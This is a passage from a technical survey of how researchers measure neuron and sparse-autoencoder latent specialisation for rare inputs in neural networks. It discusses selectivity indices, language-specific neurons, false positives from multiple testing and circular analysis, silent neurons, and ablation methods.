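Three of the eight measures reverse their ranking of the neurons when only the mix of inputs changes. Which neuron should rank first depends on the purpose: someone who wants to miss as few rare inputs as possible would prefer the broad neuron, but the strict one is much more plausibly a specialist. For on-or-off activations, a paper that reports p, q and b gives readers enough to calculate every figure in the table.

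### Thresholds and negative activations

The broad and strict neurons could be the same neuron at two thresholds. Raising the threshold might cut the share of rare inputs it fires on from 80% to 60% and the share of common inputs from 2% to 0.01%, which would raise its precision from 4% to 86%. A precision figure therefore means little without the threshold and the recall at that threshold.

Many studies count a neuron as firing when its activation is above zero. This threshold suits ReLU, but GELU can output values down to about −0.17, and SiLU, which the Llama models use, down to about −0.28. A neuron that outputs −0.05 on every rare input and −0.25 on every common one separates the two kinds perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but never fires by this definition. Both firing rates are zero, so their ratio and the entropy are undefined. The class selectivity index is 0.20 / −0.30 = −0.67, which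 wrongly suggests a preference for common inputs. If one mean is slightly positive and the other slightly negative, the denominator can be close to zero and the index can take almost any value.

### Supposed object detectors in image networks

These statistics also give conflicting results for real neurons. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several of them on AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Earlier researchers had described some of AlexNet's units as object detectors because over 75% of the 60 images that most strongly activated each one showed the same kind of thing.

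By that standard, unit 1199 in one of the later layers was an excellent detector of Monarch butterflies. Monarchs made up 59 of its top 60 images, and its class selectivity index was 0.92. But those 59 were under 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the data, and 72 Monarchs didn't activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues then lowered the threshold to where p − q reached its maximum of 0.82. They report that over 99% of the images above this threshold showed something other than a Monarch, though their other figures imply at most about 98.7%. The difference doesn't affect the argument.

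Only about one image in 580 was a Monarch, so the unit behaved like the strict neuron at the high threshold and the broad one at the low threshold. Gale and colleagues prefer measures from signal detection, including the greatest value of p − q, which they call maximum informedness. This measure also ignores the base rate, so a score of 0.82 does not show that nearly all the firings are false alarms. The base rate was also artificial, because the image collection has roughly similar numbers of photographs in each class. Monarchs are presumably rarer among photographs in general, so the unit's precision would be even lower there.

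The measures often disagreed about which units were selective. In layer fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but for only 14 units did more than 90% of the top 60 images come from one class. For the hidden unit with the highest index, 0.94, only 11 of the top 100 images came from a single class. Another unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top 100 images was orangutans. Across units, the correlation between the index and maximum informedness was only 0.14.

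Gale and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the many images that produce zero activation. Because the index compares means, it depends heavily on how many images in each class activate the unit at all. In one of their constructed examples, a unit that responds to only one image has a perfect index for that image's class. In another, a unit responds strongly to all images and slightly more to those in one class. Its index is 0.06, even though all its strongest activations are on that class.

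They also calculated what share of a class's images activated a unit more strongly than every image outside the class. The highest share was 8%, again for Monarchs. This test is harsh, since one mislabelled photograph at the top of the ranking would reduce the score to zero, but the pattern was similar when they allowed 5% false alarms. They found no better detectors among the units they checked in two later networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Every unit that another method had labelled a bus detector had at least 40 non-bus images among its top 100.

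Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They accept that unit 1199 responds to some feature that is more frequent in Monarchs, and they cite an ablation study in which removing selective units tended to harm the matching class most. They object to the word "detector", but acknowledge that what counts as one is a matter of terminology.

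### Neurons for under-represented languages

In multilingual models, the rare inputs can be texts in languages that make up little of the training data. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced an entropy measure for finding neurons specific to particular languages. They took 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language and recorded the share of tokens on which each neuron's activation was above zero. They calculated the entropy of these rates across languages and kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. To exclude neurons that rarely fire, they also required a high firing rate in at least one language (above 51.5% in the largest model).

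Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of Vietnamese tokens and 1% of tokens in each of six other languages. Its entropy is 0.47, using natural logarithms, against a maximum of 1.95. The entropy is low because the neuron fires at a much higher rate on Vietnamese, but the measure treats all seven languages as equally common. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) says that about 5% of Llama 3.1's training data is non-English, spread over more than 30 languages, which averages under 0.17% each. If Vietnamese made up 0.17% of that data and the neuron fired on 1% of everything else, only about 9% of its firings in the training data would be on Vietnamese. Selecting neurons by low entropy can also pick out ones that several languages share, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out.

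Tang and colleagues tested the selected neurons by setting their activations to zero in LLaMA-2 and other models. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose mainly in the language whose neurons they had removed. They also had GPT-4 grade the largest LLaMA-2 model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score from 3.70 to 2.74, while removing random neurons lowered it to 3.53. Removing a language's neurons also reduced performance in related languages. For example, removing the French neurons lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29. Raising the neurons' activations to their average for a language made the model more likely to answer in that language. For Indonesian, the share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99%. When Tang and colleagues calculated the entropy from mean activations instead of firing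 rates, removing the selected neurons reduced performance in other languages more.

Later tests have been less favourable. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) repeated the removal in the smallest LLaMA-2 model and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Each row below shows the effect of removing neurons selected for that row's language.

| Test | Unchanged model | Entropy-selected neurons removed | Same number of random neurons removed |
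|---|---|---|---|
| English (MMLU) | 45.8% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| Chinese (C-Eval) | 34.7% | 34.1% | 31.7% |
| Vietnamese (Belebele) | 37.2% | 38.3% | 36.0% |

Removing random neurons did more harm in all three languages. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, since a model can choose between four answers without being able to write fluent Vietnamese. Le and Li instead selected neurons by their estimated contribution to the output. Removing their Vietnamese neurons cut the Vietnamese score to 22.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but it cut the English score to 35.2%.

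*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) blames part of the problem on the zero threshold. It compares the whole distribution of a neuron's activations in each pair of languages, including negative values, using the overlap

S = ∫ min(p₁(v), p₂(v)) dv

where p₁ and p₂ are the densities of the activation v in the two languages. An overlap of 1 means identical distributions, and 0 means no overlap. The method selects a neuron if one language, or a small group of them, has little overlap with all the others. For on-or-off activations S is 1 − (p − q), so this measure ignores the base rate as well.

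The study tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B by replacing the selected neurons' activations with their average over the other languages. The entropy measure selected 4,587 neurons, 989 of which the overlap method also selected. Replacing the activations of those 989 raised the loss in their own language about 200 times as much as in other languages. For the remaining 3,598, the loss rose only about five times as much in their own language as in others. In a control experiment, changing random neurons' activations by equally large amounts, relative to their usual variation, had about 1% of the overlap-selected neurons' effect.

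The biggest discrepancy was in English. Tang and colleagues had found only 836 English neurons in the largest LLaMA-2 model, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language, and suggested that a dominant language needs fewer specialised neurons. In the newer test, replacing the English neurons selected by entropy had no measurable effect on English. Replacing those selected by overlap raised the English loss by 1.47, and between 63% and 72% of these neurons had a negative average activation on English text. Tang and colleagues may therefore have found so few English neurons partly because they counted only activations above zero.

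Recent models make the threshold harder to choose. Their MLP layers multiply each activation by a second number before passing it on, and the product is positive about half the time in every language. Firing rates then hardly differ between languages, so entropy is less useful for telling neurons apart. When the study selected neurons using these products, the entropy measure lost most of its ability to find language-specific neurons, while the overlap method kept about two-thirds of its ability.

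The entropy measure can also confound a language with its script. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) applied it to the same sentences in their usual script and in Latin letters. If the selected neurons responded to Hindi as a language, the two versions should have produced similar lists of neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B the lists hardly overlapped. Across languages, of the neurons on at least one list, typically under 30% were on both. The romanised lists also had almost nothing in common with the English one. Shuffling the words in each sentence changed the lists much less than romanising them did. The lists still differed in larger models that could translate romanised text reasonably well, so a failure to understand the text is unlikely to explain the difference. Many "Hindi neurons" therefore appear to be neurons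 for Hindi in its usual script, much as the invented rare-word neuron responded to capitals.

Script could also explain some of the large neuron counts for under-represented languages. In Llama 3.1, Gurgurov and colleagues found 1,492 neurons for Tibetan and 781 for Hindi, but fewer than 400 each for Swedish and Danish. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found more neurons for Persian and Danish than for English, and suggests that models devote extra capacity to under-represented languages. Danish and English share an alphabet, so script can't be the whole explanation, although the threshold problem may have lowered the English count. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) lists 8,239 neurons for Welsh and 3,557 for Afrikaans in Mistral-Nemo, though these languages also share an alphabet. Afrikaans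 may share neurons with close relatives such as Dutch, which would reduce the number that look specific to it.

It is also unclear how much these neurons can help under-represented languages. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) changed their activations during reasoning and question-answering tests and gained less than one percentage point of accuracy for low-resource languages. Gurgurov and colleagues had more success adding a language's average activations to the existing ones instead of replacing them, which improved translation scores by up to 10%. In a separate test, they tried to make Llama 3.1 answer in a chosen language by also switching off the neurons for the language of the question. This worked 55% of the time across 21 languages, but less often for those that were probably scarce in the training data.

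## How few rare examples and many neurons produce false specialists

A firing rate measured on a few dozen rare inputs can be far from the true rate. This error would be a minor problem for a single neuron, but researchers usually test thousands and report those with the highest scores. These are the neurons whose scores are most likely to be inflated by chance.

### Specialists from pure chance

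Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, and each fires at random on 2% of inputs, whether rare or common, so none is a specialist. A researcher has 50 rare inputs and enough common ones to measure the 2% rate accurately. She calls a neuron a specialist if it fires on at least five of the 50 rare inputs, a rate of 10%, which is five times the rate on common inputs.

On average, a neuron fires on 50 × 0.02 = 1 of the rare inputs. The binomial distribution gives the probability that it fires on exactly k of them:

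P(k) = C(50, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(50−k)

C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from 50. For k = 5, there are 2,118,760 ways, and the probability is 0.27%.

| Rare inputs the neuron fires on | Probability | Expected number of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4% | 3,642 |
| 1 | 37.2% | 3,716 |
| 2 | 18.6% | 1,858 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 607 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 145 |
| 5 | 0.27% | 27 |
| 6 | 0.04% | 4 |
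| 7 or more | 0.006% | 0.6 |

The last three rows total about 32 neurons that look at least five times more responsive to rare inputs. The most responsive of them will usually have fired on six or seven of those inputs.

A larger sample of rare inputs would quickly solve this problem. With the same fivefold cut-off, the expected number of false specialists is about 600 for 20 rare inputs, 32 for 50, 0.3 for 100 and less than 0.001 for 200.

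Neurons that rarely fire are more likely to be mistaken for specialists. If the 10,000 neurons each fired on 0.1% of inputs, a neuron that fired on just one of the 50 rare inputs would look 20 times more responsive to them. About 490 neurons would reach that ratio by chance. A neuron for one rare concept would presumably fire about this rarely, so the ratio is least reliable for the neurons that researchers most want to find.

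*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a real example of chance findings. Its title refers to a neuroscience study in which a dead salmon was shown photographs of people in an MRI scanner. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of places tested. The 2025 paper describes a similar experiment on a BERT model with random weights. The experiment used 300 sentences from film reviews to test many directions in the model's activations for a correlation with positive or negative sentiment. Some had a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a correlation at least that strong would arise less than 5% of the time if there were no real relationship. The paper reports that a standard correction for the number of tests removes these findings.

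### Why the best scores are exaggerated

Now suppose that 100 of the 10,000 neurons are real specialists, firing on 10% of rare inputs and 2% of common ones. The cut-off of five firings selects about 57 of them, along with 32 of the other 9,900. These 89 neurons fire on an average of 12% of the 50 rare inputs used to select them, but would average only 7% on 50 new ones.

Most of the fall comes from the 32 chance neurons, whose rate drops from about 10% to 2%. The real specialists' rate also falls, from 13% to 10%, because the cut-off selected those that happened to fire more than usual on the original 50 inputs.

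A high score from a small sample can be weaker evidence than a modest score from a large one. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, simulated pairs of unrelated variables. The correlations that passed a significance test by chance were roughly 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 observations and 0.2 to 0.25 with 100.

Using the same data to select neurons and to measure them is called circular analysis, or double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues explained the problem in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). They used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They selected brain locations that responded differently between any two conditions, using all the data. They then trained a classifier on half the scanning runs and tested it on the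 other half. It appeared to identify both the type of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. The classifier had separate training and test data, but the locations had been chosen partly using the test data. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues chose the locations without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%, which was still above chance.

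Correcting the selection for multiple tests doesn't remove this bias. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to D. They found the region by looking for places that responded more to A than to D, properly correcting for the number of places tested. When they then compared A with B in the same data, the region appeared to respond significantly more to A in 20 of 100 simulations. A valid test would have produced about five such false positives.

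They also show that a selection rule that seems neutral can introduce the bias when one condition has less data. By their argument, a researcher would introduce it by adding each neuron's firing rates on rare and common inputs, keeping the neurons with the highest totals, and then comparing the two rates. With 50 rare inputs and 50,000 common ones, nearly all the random variation in the total comes from the rare inputs. In the example with no real specialists, this rule would therefore select almost exactly the same 32 neurons as before.

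Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They didn't think all of those papers' main claims were wrong, since the distorted result was sometimes a minor one and the distortion could be small.

### Confirming specialists on new rare inputs

Measuring the selected neurons on a second set of rare inputs, not used to select them, removes this bias. If the researcher again requires at least five firings on 50 inputs, 32 of the 57 real specialists pass, but on average only about 0.1 of the 32 chance neurons do. The average firing rate of all 89 selected neurons on the second set is also an unbiased estimate of their average rate on rare inputs in general.

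Splitting the data reduces the number of specialists found. If a researcher instead used all 100 rare inputs in one search and required at least ten firings, the search would find about 55 real specialists and 0.3 chance ones, compared with the 32 confirmed by the split. But the firing rates measured in that search would be exaggerated, so the split is better for measuring how specialised the neurons are.

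Cross-validation uses more of the data by holding out a different part each time and averaging the results. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the researcher has to repeat the selection for each held-out part. Selecting neurons once on all the data and then cross-validating would be circular, as would changing the firing threshold after seeing the held-out results and testing again on the same held-out inputs.

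### Setting a cut-off for thousands of neurons

A permutation test estimates how high scores can go by chance without assuming a binomial distribution. The researcher calculates each neuron's score, then shuffles the "rare" and "common" labels and calculates the scores again. After B shuffles, a neuron's p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(B + 1). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 shuffles are enough to get below 0.05, but that is for a single test. When testing 10,000 neurons, the Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each neuron needs a p-value of 0.000005 or less. Reaching that threshold would take at least 199,999 shuffles.

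Another option, which takes less computation, is to record the highest score of any neuron in each shuffle. If a neuron's real score beats at least 95% of these maximum scores, there is at most about a 5% chance that a search with no real specialists would produce a score that high. Applying the same shuffled labels to every neuron preserves the correlations between neurons. In the invented example, the maximum reaches eight firings in about 6% of shuffles and nine in 0.6%, so the cut-off would be nine, but only about six of the 100 real specialists fire that often.

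Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict standard. Instead of trying to avoid even one false finding, they limit the expected share of findings that are false. The researcher chooses a limit q and sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. The procedure finds the largest i for which

p_(i) ≤ (i/m) × q

and accepts the findings with the i smallest p-values. One of their examples was a heart-attack trial with 15 comparisons. At 0.05, the Bonferroni correction accepted three of them. The new procedure also accepted a fourth, a reduction in deaths, because its p-value of 0.0095 was below 4/15 × 0.05 = 0.013.

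The table shows the effect of different cut-offs on the invented layer of 100 real specialists and 9,900 other neurons.

| Minimum firings out of 50 | Real specialists found | Chance neurons found | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57 | 32 | 36% |
| 6 | 38 | 4.7 | 11% |
| 7 | 23 | 0.6 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 12 | 0.06 | 0.5% |
| 9 | 6 | 0.006 | 0.1% |

With q at 5%, the procedure would typically require seven firings and find 23 real specialists, about four times as many as the stricter method. However, Benjamini and Hochberg's proof assumes that the tests are independent, and neurons in the same layer are often correlated.

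None of these methods shows that training produced the specialisation. A neuron with random weights will respond more to some words than others, and if the rare set contains only a few different words, it may respond to several of them. That preference is real and would reappear when the same words occur in new contexts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the harder cases as those where an effect is large compared with chance but not with a randomised network. It recommends running the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights. If that network contains as many "rare-word neurons" as the trained one, training may not have produced them.

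### Tokens from the same document

The binomial calculation assumes that the 50 rare inputs are independent, but rare words tend to cluster. *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) describes this as burstiness, meaning that a rare word that has occurred once in a document is likely to occur there more often than its average frequency suggests. For example, a page that mentions zirconium once will probably mention it again, in similar sentences and on the same topic.

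Suppose the 50 rare inputs come from ten documents, five from each. In the extreme case, a neuron fires on either all five inputs from a document or none of them, so one document is enough to produce five firings. The probability of firing on at least one of the ten documents is 1 − 0.98^10 = 18%, so about 1,830 of the 10,000 neurons would look like specialists, instead of 32. Real neurons will be less consistent within a document, but the true number of false specialists could still be far above 32.

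Treating such observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%, which gave too little information to be sure.

Shuffling the labels of individual tokens has the same flaw, because it breaks up the clusters and makes high scores look rarer than they are. *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (2023) addresses a similar problem in testing whether a word is more frequent in one collection of texts than in another. It shuffles whole documents between the collections, which assumes that document lengths don't differ systematically between them. For neurons, the researcher could match every rare token with a common one from the same document, then choose at random, for each document, whether to swap the labels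 in all its pairs. Ten documents allow only 1,024 combinations of swaps, another sign that the 50 tokens contain little information.

### Testing sparse autoencoder latents against fakes

Sparse autoencoders increase the number of tests because they can have tens of thousands of latents. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) looked for latents associated with positive or negative sentiment using Model-X knockoffs, a method that compares every latent with a fake counterpart. The autoencoder had 32,768 latents and was trained on one layer of Pythia-70M, and the test used 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The same method could use "rare" and "common" as the labels.

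He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation and put their activations in a matrix X, with one row per sentence and one column per latent. After subtracting each column's mean, he generated the fakes as

X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + ULᵀ, where LLᵀ = 2S − SΣ⁻¹S

Here I is the identity matrix, Σ is the covariance matrix of the latents, U contains normally distributed random numbers, and S is a diagonal matrix that controls how much each fake differs from its original. If S were zero, the fakes would be exact copies. With a positive S, each fake still has the same covariance with every other latent as its original does. Since the formula doesn't use the sentiment labels, a fake can't contain information about sentiment that isn't in the real latents.

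Enkhbayar then trained a classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. Each latent's score, W, is the size of its own weight minus the size of its fake's weight. If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of scores below −t therefore gives an estimate of how many useless latents have scores above t. The cut-off is the smallest t for which

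(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

With q set to 0.1, the cut-off was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 latents (25%) passed. This formula implies that at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or less.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations, but that doesn't follow. A latent might have failed because the test was too weak to detect its contribution, or because another latent carried the same information. It might also respond reliably to something other than sentiment.

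The guarantee on false findings also depends on the fakes having the right distribution. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation because a latent in this kind of autoencoder is zero on most inputs and never negative. The true share of false findings could therefore be above 10%. He also reports only one random seed, and another random draw of the fakes could produce a different list. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was on its training data. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method detects association, not causation.

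For rare inputs, the biggest limitation is the initial selection of latents. The method needs more sentences than latents, so he tested only the most active 1.6% of the dictionary, which he acknowledges may miss rare but important latents. Testing the whole dictionary on the same data wouldn't help much, because a latent that fires on one sentence in 10,000 has about a 66% chance of never firing in 4,096 sentences.

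### What zero firings can show

A small sample can also hide a real specialist. If a neuron fires on a proportion p of inputs, the probability that it never fires in n independent inputs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, since ln 0.05 is close to −3. A neuron that never fires in n inputs could therefore have a true firing rate of up to about 3/n, with 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the same rule for medical side effects in samples of more than 30, and warns that observing none doesn't prove that a treatment has none.

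If a neuron fires on none of 50 rare inputs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its true firing rate for rare inputs is about 6%. If it fires on 2% of common inputs, it could still fire up to about three times as often on rare ones.

Zero firings on common inputs can be just as misleading. The strict neuron described earlier, which fires on 60% of rare inputs, would probably not fire on any of 1,000 common ones. A researcher could conclude only that its rate on common inputs is below about 0.3%. If one input in 1,000 is rare, between 17% and 100% of the neuron's firings could be on rare inputs. To show that at least half of them are, the researcher would need about 5,000 common inputs without a firing.

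Sometimes the sample contains no relevant inputs. A type of input that occurs on average once per million tokens has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of a million tokens, because (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e. With a sample of three million tokens, the chance falls to 5%. Clustering makes absence more likely. If the inputs come in groups of five, with one group per five million tokens, a million-token stretch of text has about an 82% chance of containing none.

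### Silent neurons in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran into this problem with OPT, Meta's 2022 family of language models. They studied models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so they recorded which neurons ever had an activation above zero. Their sample had over 20 million tokens from sources including Wikipedia, Reddit, computer code, mathematics problems, legal texts and medical abstracts.

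In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons never fired. Larger models had more of these silent neurons, all in the first half of the network. In the layers with the most silent neurons, the remaining neurons also fired least often. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly process words and short phrases, which are few enough that a large model can have neurons dedicated to some of them.

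They found evidence for this among the neurons that did fire. In a smaller sample of over 5 million tokens, the largest model had 5,351 neurons that detected particular tokens. Each fired on at least 95% of the occurrences of up to five tokens, usually variants of one word, and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its firings. But the detected words include common ones, such as "he", "school" and "weather". For rare tokens, the test is also less demanding than it sounds. A token that occurs once per million would appear about five times in 5 million tokens, and a neuron that fires on only 55% of its occurrences has a 5% chance of firing on all five.

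Voita and colleagues recognised that a silent neuron might be unable to fire, or might respond to a pattern too rare to appear in their sample. They argued that the second possibility would further support the idea of dedicated neurons, but it would do so only if someone found the patterns.

Under the 3/n rule, a neuron that never fired in the sample of 20 million tokens could still have a firing rate of up to 0.15 per million, and clustering would raise that limit. At that rate, it would fire 15,000 times in 100 billion tokens of training data, which could be enough for it to learn something useful. Other neurons fired only at the first few positions of a text, regardless of its content, so a neuron that almost never fires does not necessarily respond to rare content.

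The results don't apply directly to newer models that use GELU or SiLU, because neurons in those models almost never output exactly zero. Sparse autoencoder latents can be exactly zero, so the same question applies to a latent that never fires.

If a neuron never fires in a sample, ablating it on that sample reveals nothing, because replacing an activation of zero with zero has no effect. Running the model on much more text might reveal what the neuron responds to. Its weights can also help. Most transformers rescale the vector x before it enters an MLP layer, which limits the length of x and therefore the highest value the neuron can reach before ReLU. If that maximum is below zero, no input can make the neuron fire, but a neuron with a maximum above zero could still be silent on all real text.

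## Testing specialisation by changing the neuron

A neuron can fire mainly on rare inputs, and keep doing so on new data, without the model using its signal. For example, removing Neuron B in the opening example changed nothing. To test whether a model depends on a neuron, researchers ablate it by replacing its activation with another value, then measure how the loss changes. The result depends on the replacement value, the comparison inputs and whether other parts of the network can perform the same function.

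### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Let a(x) be the neuron's activation on input x, and let w be its column of W_out. The neuron adds a(x)w to the layer's output, so replacing a(x) with a value r changes that output by (r − a(x))w. The three usual choices are

zero: r = 0; mean: r = E[a(x′)]; resample: r = a(x′)

Here x′ is a random input from some reference set, and E is the average over that set. The strict neuron from earlier illustrates how each choice affects a usually silent neuron. It fires on 60% of rare inputs and 0.01% of common ones, and one input in 1,000 is rare. Suppose its activation is 5 when it fires and 0 otherwise.

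| Replacement | Where the neuron fires | Where it is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 becomes 0 | No change |
| Mean over all data | 5 becomes 0.0035 | 0 becomes 0.0035 |
| Resample from all data | 5 almost always becomes 0 | 0 becomes 5 about once in 1,400 inputs |
| Mean over rare inputs | 5 becomes 3 | 0 becomes 3 |
| Resample from rare inputs | 5 stays at 5 in 60% of cases | 0 becomes 5 in 60% of cases |

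The first three rows are nearly equivalent, but the mean over rare inputs leaves 60% of the neuron's signal in place on rare inputs, and on common inputs it adds a signal that normally accompanies rare ones. An experiment using this mean would understate the neuron's importance for rare inputs and probably exaggerate its importance for common ones.

This is easy to do by accident, because *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the mean over the inputs of the task under study. If that task is "predict rare tokens", the mean is 3. Setting the neuron to 3 tests whether the model needs it to distinguish between rare inputs. A researcher should use the mean over all data to test whether the model needs the signal that an input is rare.

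Zero is a less natural choice for neurons that use GELU or SiLU. If such a neuron outputs −0.1 on most inputs, zero ablation changes its output on nearly all inputs. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) proposes using the neuron's most common activation instead, which it estimates by sorting activations into narrow bins and taking the middle of the fullest one. For a neuron that is usually silent, this is the value it outputs when silent.

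### Damage from unnatural values

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which ablation can harm a model. Deletion removes information that the model was using, and only this kind of harm shows what the component was for. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or put it in a state that never occurred in training.

One way to reduce spoofing is to replace the neuron's value with the constant r that harms the model least. A random replacement that doesn't depend on the input is a mixture of constants, so on average it can't do less harm than the best constant. Both replacements remove all the neuron's information about the input, so any extra harm from the random one must come from spoofing.

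They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences where the model must name the person who receives something. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. By this measure, most of the damage from the usual methods came from the replacement value. However, the components were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and whole MLP layers. Replacing a single neuron's value makes a smaller change, and zero is a natural value for a neuron that is usually silent.

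The most harmful replacement differs between networks. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation in an image network. Pochinkov and colleagues ablated half the attention neurons in the language model Mistral 7B. Its next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 51% with their most-common-value method, 50% with the mean and 48% with zero, but to 18–27% with resampling. They resampled from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, so resampling from ordinary text would probably do less harm.

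*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that reproduce most of its performance on a task. Its main findings for circuits made of neurons held under both zero and mean ablation, which is some reassurance that the choice of replacement value doesn't always change the conclusions. Still, running an experiment with two replacement values is an easy check.

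Changing a neuron can give it a value that is normal for that neuron but doesn't normally occur in combination with the other neurons' values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two neurons whose activations always lie within a circle of radius 1. Copying the first neuron's value from the point (1, 0) into (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. This may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. It could also activate a pathway that the model never normally uses, and the resulting output might still appear to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows which successful interventions worked for the right reason.

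Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, offer a more practical check. Ablating a block of an image network changes the vector that passes to later layers. For comparison, they made a change of the same size at the same place, but shuffled its entries so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. In another network, DeiT-Small, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones, so the check can detect a difference when there is one.

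For a neuron, the equivalent is to shuffle the entries of the column w to get w′, then add (r − a(x))w′. If this raises the loss on rare inputs as much as the real ablation does, the ablation's damage probably comes from the size of the change rather than from what the neuron contributes.

### Comparing the damage on rare and common inputs

To measure causal specialisation, a researcher needs the average rise in loss on rare inputs, Δ_rare, and on matched common inputs, Δ_common. The measure is the difference:

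S = Δ_rare − Δ_common

Consider two invented neurons, D and E, in a model for which 8% of tokens are rare.

| Neuron removed | Rise in rare loss | Rise in common loss | S | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.025 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.182 |

Ranking by the rise in rare loss alone can't separate D from E, and ranking by the rise in average loss puts E far ahead because E matters for nearly every input. Only the comparison with common inputs shows that D is the plausible specialist. The ratio of the rise in rare loss to the rise in common loss would also separate them (20 against 1.1), but ratios are unreliable when the common loss barely changes. For example, a neuron that adds 0.0002 to rare loss and 0.00001 to common loss has a ratio of 20, though it hardly affects either.

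A large S can still be misleading, because the loss on rare tokens is often easier to raise. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose removing a neuron lowers the correct token's logit by 0.2 on every input. The loss then rises by 0.02 if the model had given that token a probability of 90%, but by 0.20 if the probability was 1%. Models tend to give rare tokens lower probabilities, so this neuron could look nearly as specialised as D even though removing it lowers the correct token's logit by the same amount whether the token is rare or common.

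Matching rare and common tokens on predictability reduces this problem. Another option is to measure the change in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct token. In this example the log-odds fall by 0.2 in both cases.

A researcher can also ablate two groups of neurons, one selected for rare inputs and one for common inputs, and test the effect of each on both kinds of input. If rare predictions are simply fragile, ablating either group will harm them more than common ones. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) used this design for Chinese and English neurons in 17 language models. In every model, taking the two groups together, ablation did more damage to the language the neurons were selected for. Ablating the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models when the study ranked neurons by their estimated effect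 on the loss, but in only seven of nine when it ranked them by activation.

The choice of common inputs can also conceal damage. A neuron might have little effect on common inputs overall but be essential for one group of them, such as numbers. Le and Li guard against this in multilingual models by comparing the damage to the target language with the largest damage to any other language, rather than the average damage across the other languages.

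### Random neurons as a control

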